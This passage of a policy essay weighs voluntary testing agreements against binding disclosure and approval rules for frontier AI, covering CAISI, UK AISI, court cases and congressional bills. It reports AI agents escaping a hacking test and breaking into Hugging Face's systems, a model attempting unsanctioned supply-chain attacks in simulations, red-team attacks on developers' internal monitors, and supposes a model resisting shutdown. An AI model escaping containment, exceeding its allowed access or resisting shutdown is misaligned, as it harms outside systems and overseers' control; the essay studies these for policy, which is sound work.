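In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI now reflected updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The centre's director, Chris Fall, said the new agreements would help "scale our work in the public interest" (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). UK AISI reached research agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and with Microsoft in May 2026.

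In September 2026, UK AISI lost some of its access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". On 22 September the company launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI would not get to test these models either, according to press reports cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

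Two days after those launches, Politico explained that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and adds that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior American official, whom Politico did not name, said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's record of testing Anthropic's earlier models before release, unless American agencies had finished testing those models first.

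In an executive order signed in June 2026, President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. This order of testing need not do much harm if the American agencies are quick. But if a company has a model ready six weeks before launch and the agencies use their full 30 days, the British are left with 12. Outsiders can't tell how long the agencies take, because the White House finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

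Washington had reversed the request by 11 October, according to the Telegraph story in The Straits Times. The institute continued to publish findings in the meantime. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. But the institute lost the chance to find such behaviour in the September models before their release. Anthropic had worked closely with UK AISI for two years and still appears to have gone along with its own government's request, so this kind of goodwill seems to last only until someone more powerful asks for something else.

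### Would a right of access produce more?

The case for voluntary access rests mainly on what testers can fix when they work closely with a developer's engineers. The clearest example is Constitutional Classifiers, a system Anthropic uses to spot and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that CAISI and UK AISI each tested several versions of the system on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and that their findings helped to strengthen it. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but its account is more believable because the company also admits that its defences had holes.

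UK AISI's testing has since gone further inside the companies. In July 2026 it described attacking the monitors that frontier developers run on their own internal systems, to see what they would miss. Requiring developers to hand over a finished model before release would not cover this kind of testing.

Companies have good reason to show unfinished defences to a friendly laboratory but hide them from an inspector who might fine them. With a legal right of access, an institute could demand a copy of the model, with its safeguards off, for 20 working days, but it could hardly force an engineer to mention that the model does much better with a different prompt. Once lawyers start to review every answer, testers might get the documents they request but miss useful hints they didn't know to ask for. The Congressional Research Service notes that even the voluntary American framework may expose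 companies to more probing questions about their training data and internal tests. A penalty for wrong answers would make companies even more careful about what they disclose.

This is mostly conjecture, however. The European Commission gained the power to demand access only in August 2026, too recently to show whether engineers become more guarded. Developers would also still have some of their present reasons to help, since they would rather learn about a jailbreak from a government tester than from a criminal.

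A weakness of voluntary testing is that its findings have improved safeguards more visibly than they have affected release decisions. Anthropic launched the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet after both institutes had got past its safeguards. That was defensible for a model that could complete about a third of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, but it would be much harder to defend for one that can take over a corporate network. A right of access alone wouldn't change this, since the developer would still decide when to launch.

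A legal right would secure terms that are easy to write down, such as which version testers get, by what date and for how many days. A British law would still have faced Washington's request in September. A legal right would add least with companies like Anthropic, which have given the institutes more help than a statute would probably require, and it might put that help at risk. It would add most with developers that have signed no agreement, because they give the testers no help that a law could put at risk.

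## The case for voluntary standards

Defenders of voluntary standards can point to an American tradition that long predates AI. Private bodies write most US technical standards, from pipe fittings to electrical wiring, and the government generally uses them. Congress made this practice law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. A federal agency that needs a technical standard must use one from a voluntary consensus body, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget. That office defines these bodies by their procedures: they are open, balance the interests involved, hear objections and appeals, and reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

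The Act governs who writes a standard, but not whether anyone has to follow it. Cities, for example, regularly turn private electrical codes into law. NIST guidelines also aren't consensus standards under the Act, because government staff write them, even if they invite comments. Still, the tradition supports having the people who will use a standard agree on it first and making it mandatory later, if at all. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework followed that order. NIST wrote it with industry and published it for voluntary use in 2014, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it in 2017.

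Trade associations such as the Information Technology Industry Council favour voluntary standards for AI, as do free-market institutes. British ministers adopted their own version of this approach when they set up UK AISI as a laboratory and said it was not a regulator. Five arguments recur among these supporters.

### Methods change faster than rules

Tests for dangerous abilities go out of date within a year or two, as the jump in UK AISI's cyber results between 2024 and 2026 shows. Legislatures usually take longer than that to amend a law, so a law that names the tests will soon require outdated ones.

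But a law could require a developer to report which tests it ran, how many attempts the model got and what score would have counted as evidence of danger, without naming any tests itself. It could leave the methods to a document that experts revise. These reporting requirements would have made sense in 2024 and still would today. Voluntary documents can also be slow to appear. NIST's draft on uplift studies, for example, came more than two years after its first draft on misuse.

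The argument that voluntary standards can be updated faster than binding ones depends on how long a better testing method takes to reach each after testers adopt it. If it takes years to reach the text that a binding law relies on but months to reach voluntary guidance, the argument holds.

### Companies tell a partner more than an inspector

Engineers volunteer less information when an answer could lead to a fine, so testers might learn less under a legal duty to disclose. Anthropic's work with the two institutes on its jailbreak defences is good evidence that a company can be open with a partner.

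A close partnership can leave the government well informed and the public no better off, since a company talks freely to a partner partly because the partner will keep quiet. Such partnerships also cover only willing companies, and even Anthropic withheld models from UK AISI in September 2026 when the White House asked it to.

The same developers now deal with the EU AI Office under a legal duty and with CAISI by voluntary agreement. If CAISI keeps finding flaws that companies fix before release, while the AI Office mostly receives polished documents, that will support the argument for partnership.

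### A fixed rule invites compliance with its letter

California's AB 2013 shows how a binding disclosure rule can yield little useful information. Since January 2026 the law has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics such as the sources of the datasets and whether they include copyrighted material. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI grouped the data for all its systems into broad classes, including public material, data from partners and synthetic data, and said it began collecting around 2018. An illustrator can learn almost nothing from that summary about whether OpenAI trained a model on a particular drawing.

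The general argument is that a binding rule can require only what its drafters managed to describe. A company that faces a penalty will disclose what the rule describes and its lawyers will cut anything more, leaving a report that meets every requirement but contains little information.

Some of this vagueness comes from the statute, which requires only a summary. Studies of company promises show that voluntary reports can be just as vague, and nobody can make the company revise them. California could at least sue a developer over an inadequate summary, probably under its unfair competition law. A fair test would use the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues to score the same developer's biology reports before and after a legal duty to disclose takes effect. If the reports get longer but answer no more of the awkward items, the critics of fixed rules are right.

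### Developers can go elsewhere

A company can build a model in one country and sell it in others. A national rule adds cost and delay, so the company may choose not to sell in a small market that has one. That country could then lose access to the model while the risk stays the same everywhere else. This was Jonathan Reynolds's reason for rejecting compulsory tests in Britain.

Companies sometimes hold products back because of regulation. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a multimodal version of its Llama model in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. But its difficulty was mainly with data protection law, which left it unsure whether it could train on users' posts at all. A duty to send in a report is much easier to meet, and a developer can't escape it by moving its laboratory if the law applies to any model on sale locally. xAI sued over AB 2013, but it still posted a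 summary and kept selling in California.

California is a much larger market than most countries, so its experience may not apply to Britain. Reynolds would have a point if the delay between a model's American release and its release in a smaller country grew after that country's reporting law took effect, provided the country had no other unusual restrictions.

### Disclosure can turn into permission

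Writing for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that reviewing models before release gives an agency leverage over developers. A developer earns nothing from a model until it is released, so the agency can extract concessions. Later governments will inherit that leverage and may want different things. An official might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberattacks and end up asking a company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". A government could also use the review to delay a company whose owner it dislikes, which would benefit a rival.

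Loesel's example is China, which began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI in 2023. He says regulators then began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on both safety and ideology, which turned a light registration duty into a licensing requirement. He would rather have companies agree to give CAISI access to new models a few weeks before release.

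China's government controlled publishing long before chatbots, so its registry is weak evidence about countries with independent courts. A government can also gain this kind of leverage without a disclosure law, as the White House did in September when companies complied with its request. BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, noted after the June executive order that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. Under that order, the director of the NSA uses a classified process to decide which models are covered. A statute could limit such discretion by listing what officials may ask for and setting a date after which the company may release the model regardless of their views.

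California and the EU will provide better evidence than China. The argument would be much stronger with one clear case in which officials entitled only to receive reports used them to delay a release or change a model's political answers.

### When a disclosure rule compels speech

In the United States, the worry about speech is also a constitutional objection. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it, and a law that makes a company publish information about its product regulates the company's speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome of a case can depend on which of three standards the judge applies.

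| Standard | Where it applies | What the state must show | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law fails |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary | Uncertain |
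| *Zauderer* review (1985) | Compelled commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | A reasonable link to a substantial interest and no undue burden | The law survives |

In *Zauderer*, a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such advertisements to mention court costs. Courts usually gave governments similar leeway to require factual disclosures from businesses until 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law in *NIFLA v. Becerra*. The law required crisis pregnancy centres, which discourage abortion, to tell clients about state-funded abortions. The court reasoned that this leeway did not extend to a topic as controversial as abortion.

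Judges have since treated less obvious subjects as controversial too. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a local law requiring a warning about mobile phone radiation in 2019. But courts have rejected compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in fried food, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Researchers disagree about AI risk too, so courts would probably reject a law that made developers call their models dangerous.

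In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked two more California disclosure laws. One required social media companies to report on how they moderated subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that the state could make a company publish its existing policies, but objected that this law forced companies to address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The other law required online services to assess how their products might expose children to harmful content, which the court saw as making businesses give opinions. The court applied the First Amendment even though these assessments would have gone to the state in confidence. Requiring AI developers to send risk reports to a government institute instead of the public may therefore not avoid the First Amendment problem.

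#### The AI test case

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026, in a decision that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. But he applied *Central Hudson* rather than the easier *Zauderer* test, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win once there was evidence on how useful the summaries are.

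The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remained in force. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI also made a compelled-speech claim against Colorado's AI Act. The Justice Department moved to join that suit, but on equal-protection grounds.

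#### Facts and opinions about risk

A climate case may matter more for AI safety reports than xAI's own case. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had challenged. The court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that requirements to report suppliers' and customers' emissions and to publish assessments of the financial risks of climate change were probably unconstitutional.

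According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority allowed Scope 1 and 2 emissions reports because they contain facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment. The risk assessments, by contrast, made companies "answer a speculative and contested policy question". Companies had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and effects on reputation, and judge how a business ought to respond. The ruling is preliminary, and one judge partly dissented.

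Suppose novices solve 60 per cent of a set of biology problems with a new model and 25 per cent with internet search. The scores, the number of participants and the safeguards in place are facts about the company's product, much like its own emissions. Judging whether the model creates an unacceptable risk of catastrophe involves a prediction about what strangers will do with it and a value judgement. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclosures about how they assess and reduce risk. The frameworks are existing policies, so the requirement to publish them looks fairly safe from legal challenge. The requirement to disclose risk assessments is more open to challenge, although California could argue that these assessments concern the product on sale, whereas the climate assessments covered a company's whole future.

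The best reply to the constitutional objection is *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) by the Knight Institute, which exists to defend free speech. The institute argues that laws which spread accurate information about products serve the purpose of the First Amendment and deserve relaxed review, because a few large companies otherwise control what the public can learn. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says that if judges applied strict scrutiny instead, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, whether or not it concerned AI. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that he expected the state to win.

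The compelled-speech objection may also lead to direct regulation of AI models, which its supporters wouldn't like. Under strict scrutiny, a court asks whether the state could reach its goal while restricting speech less. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the judges in the climate case named incentives for voluntary disclosure as one such alternative, which supports the voluntary approach. But the judges also named direct regulation of emissions. By the same logic, a state that can't make a developer write about catastrophic risk might still be free to restrict the dangerous model.

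The xAI appeal should show how the court treats compulsory disclosure of plain facts about AI, but only a challenge to a law like SB 53 would show how it treats compulsory risk assessments. British and European law give companies much less protection against compulsory reporting, so the objection has little force outside the United States.

### Duties that defenders accept

Opposing compulsory tests doesn't mean opposing every legal duty. The British government, for one, may still make incident reporting compulsory.

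Supporters of voluntary standards can easily accept a duty to report incidents. It doesn't depend on the latest testing methods, and officials can't use a report of a past event to approve or refuse a model's first release. In the United States, the duty would also be easier to defend constitutionally, provided the law required companies to report what happened and not their views on its wider implications.

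Mandatory reporting is harder to enforce for near-misses, because outsiders may never learn of one unless an employee chooses to record it. If companies must send every log entry to a regulator, staff may write fewer entries. A law could address this by requiring companies to report incidents that harm outsiders and protecting companies that report near-misses voluntarily.

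## The case for binding disclosure rules

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI disclosed their own containment failures around the same time. Mackenzie Arnold, managing director for US law and policy at the Institute for Law & AI, said at an August event the institute co-hosted on these failures that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" (LawAI, 2026).

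Arnold wanted mandatory incident reporting, which some defenders of voluntary standards could accept, but also wanted power to investigate and more visibility into the models companies use internally. The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models also favour binding rules, as do some of the companies those laws cover. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Meta called California's SB 53 a positive step. Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's support for the state laws as a common baseline in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

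The kind of bills that passed helps explain company support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The industry is also divided. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reports that a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman attacked Bores, a New York legislator, partly for co-sponsoring the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law.

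### Publication, testing or approval

The mildest form of binding disclosure requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results, and penalizes them if they lie or stay silent. The Great American AI Act, which members of Congress from both parties released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks. Violations of its safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

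A rule that requires testing and reporting to government goes further. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, once it has the staff, should evaluate the most capable models before release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them, but CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If CAISI can't keep up, the mandatory test only delays the release.

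The strongest form of binding rule is a requirement for approval before release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of one that fails independent tests. Most arguments for binding rules support mandatory testing more strongly than mandatory publication alone, and few justify requiring approval.

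### Harm to people outside the bargain

A developer releases a model on terms that suit itself and its customers. If someone uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, though they had no say in the release. A company that expects to bear only part of the damage will spend less on preventing it than the people at risk would want. Those people therefore have a claim to rules that require the company to test the model and tell them what it found.

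Suppose a month of extra testing costs a developer $200 million in lost sales and cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. The testing is worth $500 million to society. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the testing is worth just $50 million to the developer, so it has a financial reason to skip it.

Liability may not be an adequate substitute for a disclosure rule. A company that had to pay for all the damage its models caused would want to test them anyway, but a large enough disaster would bankrupt it before it paid in full, and victims would struggle to prove what it knew without seeing its test records. Liability could be enough if courts award damages for attacks carried out with a model's help and insurers demand test results before covering a developer, but probably not if insurers exclude catastrophic AI harm from their policies.

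### Careless companies and careful ones

A voluntary system will tend to miss the developers the public most needs to hear from, because those that cut corners on testing gain the most by withholding their results. Developers that test thoroughly have little reason to withhold theirs.

A binding law can also miss the companies that disclose least. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, and which also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A careless start-up could fall below those limits, and a foreign developer might ignore the law. A disclosure law should be judged by whether companies that said little before it took effect say more afterwards, not by whether companies that were already open publish longer reports.

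Competition can also make a careful company less careful. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores writes that when competitors skip safety steps and reach the market first, a company feels pressure to skip them too. Senator Scott Wiener's office made a similar case for his bill, SB 53, arguing that putting voluntary commitments into law would create a level playing field.

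This is a good argument for compulsory testing but a weaker one for publication. A rival could truthfully report that it had run hardly any tests and still launch first, unless customers cared enough to go elsewhere. Companies might also solve the problem themselves. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, the legislators Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) asked developers in September to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties would verify, and stressed that it would not replace legislation, according to Capitol Releases. If the companies signed one and kept to it even when breaking it would win them the market, competition would be a much weaker reason for a law.

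### Promises and comparable reports

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener's earlier and stricter bill. Wiener responded that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". A company can rewrite its own safety policy, and it has the strongest financial reason to do so when a bad test result would delay a valuable model, which is also when the public most needs the policy to hold. Once the company has withdrawn a promise, a regulator has little to enforce.

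Some revisions are improvements, though, because tests and thresholds go out of date. A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks doesn't stop them from changing those frameworks. Anthropic's proposal would require a developer to describe how it revises its framework and to certify every year that it has complied. This would catch a company that quietly ignored its policy but not one that openly weakened it. Critics could judge revisions partly by their timing. If companies loosen a threshold weeks before releasing a model that would have crossed it, Wiener is right to distrust their promises. If they tighten thresholds about as often as they loosen them, and don't make the changes just before releases, the revisions look more like maintenance.

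Even honest reports are hard to compare if each company picks its own format. A single tester, UK AISI, got two different scores for Mythos Preview, which shows how much test conditions matter. Khan thinks Congress could set up disclosure sooner than anything else in OpenAI's plan, because templates already exist. But the law would have to specify what each report must contain, and how often and where companies must file it.

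Developers could also agree on a disclosure form without a law, and the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues is already one for biology and chemistry. If the main developers adopted it over the next year or two, the case for a compulsory form would be weaker. They may not, because a company that fills in every awkward item looks worse than a rival that leaves them blank.

### What governments cannot see

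A health ministry can't prepare for a model that helps people make pathogens if it doesn't know the model exists, and the developer may have been using it internally for months. OpenAI is especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and says policymakers have little visibility into it. It wants independent assessors to examine companies' internal deployments regularly. Anthropic proposes public risk reports every six months, which would cover any internal model substantially riskier than those on sale. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators want outside testing to begin while a model is still in training.

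Rules for reporting incidents are hard to design. Anthropic would give a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it or learning facts that point to one. OpenAI took five days longer than Hugging Face, the victim, to work out what had happened, so such a rule would not have helped Hugging Face, though it might have warned other companies. Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen model weights, loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some kinds of deception outside a test designed to provoke them. The intrusion, which happened during a hacking test and injured no one, might fit none of these. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable one.

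A report is also of little use to a government that lacks the people to act on it. For each serious incident, researchers could record when the company learned of it, when officials did and when defenders acted. If defenders act no sooner where reporting is required, a lack of information isn't what delays them.

### The cost to small and open-weight developers

Large developers can't easily argue that these duties are impossible to meet. *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had agreed to follow the EU's code of practice. Anthropic says that much of the framework it published under SB 53 grew out of practices it had followed for years.

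But a rule that costs an established company almost nothing could be expensive for a newcomer. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Khan compares audits and compulsory tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier tier. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a realistic hacking test needs unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the test itself. That is at most 0.4 per cent of annual revenue for a company at Anthropic's $500 million threshold, so a high threshold answers much of this objection.

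The commentary site The Context, in *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), argues that most open-weight developers can't afford mandatory testing and that Amodei's essay ignores this. Thresholds would exempt the smaller ones. Approval is a bigger problem, because a regulator can order a company to switch off a hosted model but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. It would therefore have good reason to be stricter with open weights before release. If open-weight releases above a legal threshold became rarer or later, while those just below it carried on as before, the rules would be doing real harm.

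### What approval would require in American law

Someone can consistently support mandatory disclosure and oppose requiring approval before release, because a bad disclosure rule mostly wastes staff time, while a mistaken refusal keeps a useful model from everyone. Such mistakes are likely while tests are immature. Khan notes that two of the dangers OpenAI wants CAISI to assess, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, have no accepted measurement. Amodei writes that Anthropic preferred transparency in 2023 and 2024 because detailed rules might have missed the real risks, but Mythos Preview's hacking ability later helped persuade him that the dangers were clear enough for binding limits. Opponents of approval should reconsider if test results turn out to predict which models cause harm after release.

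Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support approval but say Congress would have to pass a law first for it to survive in an American court. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have expected clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and no agency has that authority over frontier models. Mark and Scher also doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies in an emergency.

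The First Amendment is the next obstacle. Courts are particularly suspicious of a *prior restraint*, which stops speech before it happens, and they have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms people write to train models but probably doesn't protect the weights. They advise lawmakers to assume protection and include four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last safeguard conflicts with an idea some participants raised at Bletchley, that a developer should have to prove its model safe.

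Developers would also have a right to fair procedure. To withdraw a licence, the government would normally have to give the developer notice and a hearing before an impartial decision-maker, though in an emergency it could probably act first. Mark and Scher recommend that the law define exactly when a developer becomes entitled to a licence, and suggest licences that expire unless the developer renews them.

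Speed may be the hardest part. A significant federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a second review. That is 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process, but Khan values public comment because it helps stop an agency from drifting towards the views of the companies it regulates. Congress could keep the full process for the agency's powers and let the agency update the list of tests more quickly.

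One option in Anthropic's framework avoids some of these problems. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would have to ask a court for a remedy. Unlike a licence, this option would let a developer release its model unless the government stopped it. It would probably be easier to defend than a licence, but a court might not rule until after an open-weight model had spread.

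### Publishing too much

A full test report contains hazards besides instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. Criminals can learn from a high score on a hacking test which model to use or steal. Publishing the questions also spoils the test, because developers may train later models on them.

Under Anthropic's proposal, companies could remove trade secrets and anything that would materially compromise public safety or security, but would have to state what kind of information they had removed. An independent evaluator would see the full version and publish a judgement on whether the cuts were justified. Khan thinks similar exceptions in OpenAI's plan are broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan proposes that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone settle disputes over what the public may see.

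Compulsory reporting to government creates a new danger, since anyone who broke into the regulator's files would find every developer's weaknesses in one place. The regulator could reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive records at the company instead of keeping copies. Someone worried about exposing these weaknesses might also want very little compulsory publication, even if they support compulsory reporting to government.

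Companies should publish less of their test reports if investigators find that people who misused models had worked from published ones. They should publish more if evaluators with access to the full reports find that most of the cuts hide embarrassing results rather than dangerous instructions.

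## The case for separating testing, rule-writing and enforcement

A legislature can make disclosure compulsory without turning its evaluation institute into a regulator. The institute would develop and publish testing methods, a statute or another agency would make some of them binding, and someone else would enforce them. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, favours this arrangement for the United States. He wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply methods that both government and industry respect, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement.

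This view accepts the case for binding rules but shares the worry that engineers will stop volunteering information to anyone who can fine them. It also reflects a concern about the testers' incentives. Suppose an institute writes a particular biology test into law, and its researchers later find that the test misses dangerous models. Publishing that finding would embarrass the institute and help companies contest past penalties, so the institute would have a reason to withhold it. An institute that had only advised on the rule would have less reason to do so.

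### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The most direct method is *incorporation by reference*, in which a law or regulation requires people to follow a named outside document. This gives the document legal force even though its writers had no power to make law. US federal agencies have done this with thousands of private technical standards. They must name a particular edition, and a newer one has no legal force until the agency amends its regulation. That is a serious drawback in AI, where tests go out of date quickly. A legislature could instead require companies to follow whatever the institute's latest edition contained, but then the institute would in effect be writing the law.

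Under a looser arrangement, called a *presumption of compliance*, regulators assume that a company following the named standard has met its legal duty unless they have evidence to the contrary. The company may use another method, but must then show that it satisfies the law. The EU has regulated many products this way for decades, and its code of practice for AI models works similarly.

A *safe harbour* protects a company from lawsuits. Ohio has offered one since 2018 to businesses whose cybersecurity programmes conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. If hackers steal customers' data and the customers sue for negligence, the business can use its compliance as a defence. NIST has no power over these businesses and takes no part in the lawsuits.

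An AI developer could run every test on the list, notice an alarming ability that none of them measures, and release the model anyway. Under a full safe harbour, anyone the model harmed as a result would have no claim. A milder rule would treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which a court could weigh against what the developer knew. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors", but Khan notes that it leaves open which of these two rules would apply.

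Governments can also license private auditors, which the American proposals call *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). Officials set the goal, and the auditors choose the methods and inspect the companies. This lets auditors replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature. King traces the idea to "regulatory markets", a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which licensed private regulators would compete to meet objectives set by the government.

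### Three proposals in Congress

In the summer of 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, backed three proposals that differed on CAISI's role. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish CAISI in law but give it no regulatory role. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte released with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would have had CAISI oversee private auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later the pair introduced a shorter successor, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which does not mention CAISI.

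| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's role | Tests models by voluntary agreement; its director may publish the results | Licenses auditors and receives incident reports | None |
| Who oversees developers | Nobody | CAISI's director | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Size threshold for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over three years, "large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; "very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
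| Audits | None | Every six months, by an IVO | Large: yearly check that the company follows its own framework. Very large: also an IVO report at least every six months |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million a day | $1 million a day per violation; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Funding | $20 million a year for CAISI, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year for CAISI, 2027–2029 | No budget; fees cover the cost of a register of developers |
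| State laws | No clause displacing them | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Blocks new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Status | Passed committee in June 2026; no floor vote by mid-September | Never introduced | Introduced on 23 July 2026; with two House committees in early September |

Both bills that mention CAISI would fund it, but the one with the much larger budget would also have given it regulatory work. Cybersecurity Dive reports that this bill, the Great American AI Act, would have given CAISI $300 million over three years and let it pay experts more than normal government salaries. According to Roll Call, Obernolte called the $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but later withdrew the amendment. The committee approved the bill unanimously and postponed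 the decision on funding.

H.R. 9363 gives the strongest protection of the three to what companies tell the testers. The centre could not publish information from a company without its consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This may go too far, because if a developer told the centre that its new model resisted being shut down, officials who wanted to restrict the model would have to find the same evidence elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the ban would cover the centre's own test results, since the company would have supplied only the model. If Congress passed this bill alongside the FRONTIER Act, lawyers would probably fight over that point the first time the government acted on a CAISI finding.

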